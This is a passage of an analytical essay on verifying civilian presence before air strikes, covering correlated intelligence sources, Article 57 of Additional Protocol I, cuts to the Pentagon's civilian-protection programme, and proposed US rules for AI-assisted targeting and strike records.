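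Engineers in sensor fusion, who combine readings from many sensors, call this error double counting, rumour propagation or data incest. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) prints the formula for multiplying beliefs as though they were independent, with the word "WRONG!" beside it. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, describes an extreme case in which two agents pass one estimate back and forth until their stated uncertainty approaches zero, though neither has any new data. If two desks held the same phone location with an error of 100 metres, and combined their copies ten times as if each were new, they would report an error of about 3 metres, although the phone could still be 100 metres away.

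The exact remedy is to divide out whatever the two assessments share. In the example, 4 × 4 ÷ 4 gives 4 to 1 again. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that this requires tracking the pedigree of every piece of information, meaning where it came from and who has already used it. When nobody knows the overlap, engineers often use covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the estimates instead of treating them as separate evidence. Two assessments of 80 percent would then give 80 percent. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) objects that this method is often too cautious. It would be too cautious here if the desks really had separate informants, though before a strike on a home that is usually the better mistake.

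Intelligence agencies call this problem circular reporting. In the early 2000s, forged documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger circulated among several countries' agencies, and officials thought the story came from many separate sources.

Rules that require two sources don't necessarily prevent this. The former drone operator told The Intercept that a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often involved data from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. In Yemen, he said, a phone signal found the target and aerial imagery confirmed it. A camera pointed at the phone's location will very often show a man there, whether or not he is the right one. A White House spokeswoman replied that assessments did not rest on a single piece of information, but two pieces can depend on the same mistaken phone number.

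Repeated approvals of a target file add little information if reviewers only reread it, just as rerunning the occupancy formula used in Gaza adds little about a particular house. Suppose an entry has a 90 percent chance of being right, and a reviewer who only rereads it would approve 98 percent of entries, right or wrong. After five such approvals, the chance is still 90 percent. If a reviewer also opened a recent image, and then approved only 20 percent of the wrong entries but still 98 percent of the right ones, a single approval would raise the chance to about 98 percent.

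### Where the model is too simple

Crews sometimes report people who aren't there. The formula for an empty look leaves this out, but including it changes the result very little. If crews report someone at 10 percent of empty houses, the chance that someone is there after a look with a 90 percent detection probability finds nobody is 31 percent instead of 29. After a reported sighting, the chance is 97 percent instead of 100, which is still ample reason to wait.

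Mistaking a civilian for a fighter matters far more, as the Kabul strike showed. The detection probability has to cover both seeing people and recognising them as civilians. If a crew sees someone in 90 percent of occupied houses but recognises only two-thirds of those people as civilians, the detection probability is 60 percent. After a report of "no civilians", there is then still a 62 percent chance that civilians are present.

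People can also arrive after the look. Suppose an empty house has a 4 percent chance each hour of someone coming to shelter there. If the look leaves a 29 percent chance that civilians are inside, that chance hardly changes in the next ten minutes, but after seven hours it rises to 46 percent, though departures would offset some of the increase. So a good look in the evening can be worth less by 3 a.m. than a poorer one just before the bomb is released.

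Treating a household as either present or absent also ignores its size. If each person had a separate 20 percent chance of being seen, a crew would see at least one person 36 percent of the time when two were there and 89 percent of the time when ten were. An empty picture would then be better evidence that ten people were absent than that two were. But people in one house don't behave separately, and all ten may stay inside when aircraft are overhead.

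The largest weakness is that nobody has published measurements of the most important inputs, which are how often a drone crew detects a family inside a concrete house at night and how many families never come into view. Both could be measured. Search-and-rescue researchers have run detection trials in American forests and reported the results as a sweep width, roughly the width of the strip that a searcher effectively covers. It ranged from 142 metres for a brightly visible adult in a bare winter wood to 17 metres for an inconspicuous one in dense forest. A military could run similar trials by having volunteers live in houses for several days while drone crews who don't know which houses are occupied try to find them. Volunteers who aren't afraid of being bombed would probably go outside more than a real family, so the trials would tend to overstate what a crew can detect.

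## Rules and proposals that would require a fresh, independent look

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods. No treaty specifies how likely a drone crew must be to notice civilians who are present before a commander may rely on footage that shows none. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard Article 57's rule as customary law, which binds both countries anyway.

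### What "feasible" leaves open

States commonly take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including both military and humanitarian considerations. Just Security's legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab says the standard depends on the time and resources available but requires at least reasonably current target data. US intelligence still listed the school as military. The analysis finds the strike hard to reconcile with that minimum because the building was a fixed site in an area the US could observe, and unclassified satellite images showed that its use had changed.

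That argument would require an attacker to look at a recent image of the school, but not to watch it live. For checking who is in a family home, the same minimum suggests looking shortly before the bomb falls. Just Security doesn't take the argument that far, and Article 57 doesn't mention a second look.

Other duties indirectly support a requirement for a fresh look. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and Just Security says this applies throughout planning and execution, not only when someone approves the strike. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out. But an officer who has stopped looking is unlikely to notice this, so the duty to cancel protects few people unless someone keeps checking.

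The opposing view is that commanders should have more discretion. The United States considers it enough that the attacker reasonably believed, in good faith, that the target was lawful. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took a similar view in 2000, when it reviewed NATO's bombing campaign. It said that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, but that they and their aircrews need some discretion over which resources to use. NATO had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. The committee recommended against a criminal investigation, partly because officials at another agency had given senior leaders the wrong information. Central Command could likewise argue that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave it the wrong label for the school.

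That defence works better against a war crimes charge than against the claim that the United States broke the law. Just Security says that an outdated database entry falls well short of the intent a war crime requires, but it treats failing to verify the target as itself a violation. It considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school.

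A harder problem is that feasibility depends on the resources at hand, so a government could dismiss the people who look for civilians and then say that checking was not feasible. The committee's point about setting up an effective system is the best answer, because under it the attacker is responsible for having the means to check as well as for using them.

### What remains of US policy

US doctrine already calls for corroboration. According to Just Security, the military's joint targeting manual requires staff to use current data and review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting a label from a database. A military lawyer also reviews targets at each level of command, but a lawyer who is given an outdated label can reason correctly and still approve a strike on a school. Human Rights Watch says US forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised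 them about civilians in the area. Most of this work happens before a target is approved. The "near certainty" standard that Obama announced in 2013 set a level of confidence but did not specify how to reach it.

The Pentagon's 2022 action plan for reducing civilian harm came closer to requiring a fresh look. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for real-time mapping of the civilian presence before an attack. It also provided for red teams, independent staff who challenge a plan and try to catch mistaken identifications. The Army reopened its red-team school in August 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command began training people before deployment to recognise cognitive bias.

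The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Officials then proposed abolishing or shrinking the programme, and progress reversed before anyone had announced a decision. The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a civilian-harm database that was due to start in October 2025. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The cuts don't explain every failure, because the plan's steering committee had already taken until December 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which tasks.

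Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have and follow a civilian-casualty policy. It also requires a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, although the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal that requirement. The inspector general's report concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. An analysis in Just Security goes further, saying the report reveals violations of both the policy and federal law. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying, which makes Just Security's reading more plausible.

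WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026), an interview with a ProPublica reporter, describes a poll that offered commanders options ranging from a 65 percent staff cut to eliminating the program. Hegseth made the cuts over their unanimous objections. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that a partial restoration is possible. More staff would make it easier to arrange a fresh look at a target, but commanders could still strike without one.

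### What the proposals would make mandatory

Most of the new rules US lawmakers proposed in 2026 apply to artificial intelligence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and both chambers' versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The comparison describes no provision that sets a maximum age for imagery or requires a live look before a strike on a home. Outside Congress, Brian Hudson's commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), proposes a pause after grave civilian harm.

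| Possible rule | Closest existing rule or proposal | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second source | US doctrine on reviewing all intelligence | A test of whether the sources are independent |
| A maximum age for imagery | The Israeli air force's "use by" dates for targets | A block on striking expired targets |
| A live look before a strike on a home | The 2022 plan's real-time mapping of civilians | A duty to look at the particular house |
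| A stop rule after grave harm | Hudson's proposal | A place in any of the bills |
| A record of the source each check used | Senator Kelly's bill on keeping targeting records | A list of what the record must contain |

Software already offers a version of the second-source rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. The tool always checks the global no-strike list, and users choose the search radius, any other data and how many times to run the check. Palantir acknowledges that the list can be out of date and suggests adding phone locations or recent photographs from social media. But phone locations would not be an independent check on a target that officers had found by tracking a phone. A rule would have to say that the source used to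 select the target, and anything derived from it, cannot count as the second source.

A maximum age of ninety days might be reasonable for images that show a building's use, but not for evidence of who is inside. Exceeding the limit would also need to have consequences, which the Israeli air force's "use by" dates apparently lacked. Software could block the release of an expired target until someone had looked at a new image and recorded what the building appeared to be.

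Hudson's stop rule would apply after credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would stop using the AI system involved in the harm for comparable missions, an independent reviewer would examine the data and the approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's role. He compares this to software teams that stop releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level. The International Committee of the Red Cross has likewise recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability.

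Deciding what to suspend is difficult. Hudson notes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so suspending it after Minab could have halted most of the campaign. That would have given commanders a strong reason to deny that the evidence was credible. Pausing only strikes on fixed sites that nobody had checked against a recent image would have been easier to accept and would have addressed the likely cause. Evidence from outside the military would also have to be able to trigger a suspension, because the military's own reviews often fail to detect the people it has killed.

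The bills in Congress focus on who makes the decision. The Senate committee's version of the NDAA would require that commanders and operators can supervise an AI system, intervene in or stop its use of force, and understand the context in which it operates. An officer using a phone-tracking program could meet those requirements without ever looking at the targeted house. Senator Slotkin's separate bill would allow waivers for some autonomous weapons only if their error rate were no higher than that of trained people. Nobody has published the human error rate for finding civilians indoors. Senator Schiff's bill could help produce such figures, because it would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.

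Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, criticises AI companies for drawing their red lines around fully autonomous weapons because this diverts attention from software that helps people select and validate targets. The same criticism applies to the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which three House members introduced in July. The bill would require meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker for any intentionally lethal strike by an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026), but people were already approving the strikes in Gaza.

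The House version of the NDAA covers more of the process. It would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to systems that help develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The revised directive would have to cover traceability, so it could become the basis for recording sources. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate version had come from committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators usually produce a compromise in time for votes in December or January.

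Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a much broader restriction, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. That would have stopped officers from bombing homes based on a Lavender listing. It would not have corrected the label on the two homes in Deir al-Balah, or stopped the Kabul strike team from mistaking a laptop bag for explosives. People made those mistakes, so a rule requiring an independent look would have to apply whether or not AI helped choose the target.

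The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing on some of these problems on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission cannot pass or amend bills, so the hearing could influence the NDAA only by persuading other members. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published in November, sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection. A useful question about any particular strike would be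 whether the last check used the same source that had chosen the target.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The military may currently be unable to answer even simpler questions. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped find targets for the strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

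Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that journalists asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

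The two statements don't strictly contradict, because an investigation won't find signs of something that nobody recorded. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's casualty assessments, says they don't examine the technology used to choose the target. The absence of any sign of AI is therefore very weak evidence that the military didn't use it.

This gap would undermine several of the proposed rules. A stop rule limited to AI-assisted strikes can't operate if nobody can establish which strikes used AI. Researchers also can't test Palantir's claim that its technology protects civilians. And if al-Rawi died because a program misidentified the car, the military doesn't know it needs to correct the program.

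Better records look feasible. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military, uses AI so routinely that it has a standard disclosure for AI-generated products. Staff could copy that disclosure into the target file and record the time, source, question and answer for each check. An entry might read: "2:45 a.m., new reading of the original phone. Phone is at the house. Nobody has observed the house." A commander who read this before the strike would know that an observation of the house was missing, even if five people had already approved the target.

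Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what the records should contain. The Pentagon has been moving in the opposite direction. The Intercept (2026) reports that the top commander in the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, although the database it had stopped funding could have helped. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work of its reduced civilian-protection staff. Such an assistant can't recover a source that nobody recorded in the strike file.

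### When a look is difficult or impossible

The most practical objection to requiring a fresh look is that there are too few drones. Just Security cites an Airwars count of 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, or 425 a day. Watching each one on live video for half an hour would require about nine drones overhead around the clock, and watching each for four hours would require about 71, not counting flights between sites. But most of those targets were probably not homes. A rule could require live video only where people are likely to live or shelter, and staff could use satellite images to check what fixed sites are used for before a war begins. If there were still too few drones, the military could bomb fewer homes each day.

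Air defences can make drone flights impossible, especially early in a war. Satellites can still show what a building is, and intercepted calls or people on the ground can sometimes help establish who is there. When they can't, it is safest to assume that a home is occupied. An attacker can often wait to strike a house until its forces have destroyed the air defences, but a person or a mobile launcher may be gone by then.

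David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that checking tools designed for counterinsurgency would not suit a war with China. Planners might face tens of thousands of targets a day, and he expects the most important commanders to be in deep bunkers, far from civilians. He is right that an invasion fleet does not need to be checked for civilians, but the rule should still apply where civilians are likely to be, such as apartment blocks in a port city.

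Deptula also recalled that restrictive rules once led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. Nobody knows, but letting a dangerous man escape can do real harm. His main complaint was about the approval process. Early in the war a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and in 2015 some targets in Syria took more than 45 days to clear. A target that has waited 45 days needs a new look more than one that an officer approved an hour ago. Militaries could let lower-ranking officers approve strikes more quickly and still require someone to look at the site just before weapon release.

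The risk to a military's own forces is the strongest reason for an exception. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying an F-16 over a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to drop 500-pound bombs, but he and his wingman held back because they feared killing civilians. An AC-130 gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. The delay was tolerable because the fire was not destroying vehicles or killing soldiers. If it had been, many people could have died in those 15 minutes.

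An exception for self-defence would need limits, because the Kabul strike team also believed it was stopping an imminent attack. The rule could require a commander to record the threat, how soon it would arrive and why watching for a few more minutes was too dangerous before using the exception. The Kabul team would have struggled to justify the last two points.

Requiring a fresh look could also make some strikes more likely. Suppose a commander is considering bombing 100 houses, 80 of them occupied, and a drone crew detects people in half of the occupied ones. The crew will report the other 60 houses as apparently empty, but 40 of those will have people inside. If the commander would otherwise have bombed all 100, the look saves the people in the 40 houses where the crew detected them. But if he would have bombed none, because he assumed that families were at home, and the report leads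 him to bomb the 60, he will hit 40 occupied houses that he would otherwise have spared.

Any sighting of a possible civilian should stop the strike until someone has reconsidered it. Seeing no one should not lower the estimate of how many people are inside unless the crew can explain why it would probably have seen anyone there.

If nobody can get a useful look, the attacker can wait for the target to come out, though it then has to check the street or road as well. It can also use a smaller weapon, which the law already requires it to consider. This makes the neighbours more likely to survive but does little to protect a child asleep in the same room as the target. If the expected harm is still excessive when the attacker assumes that the family is at home, Article 57 requires it not to strike.
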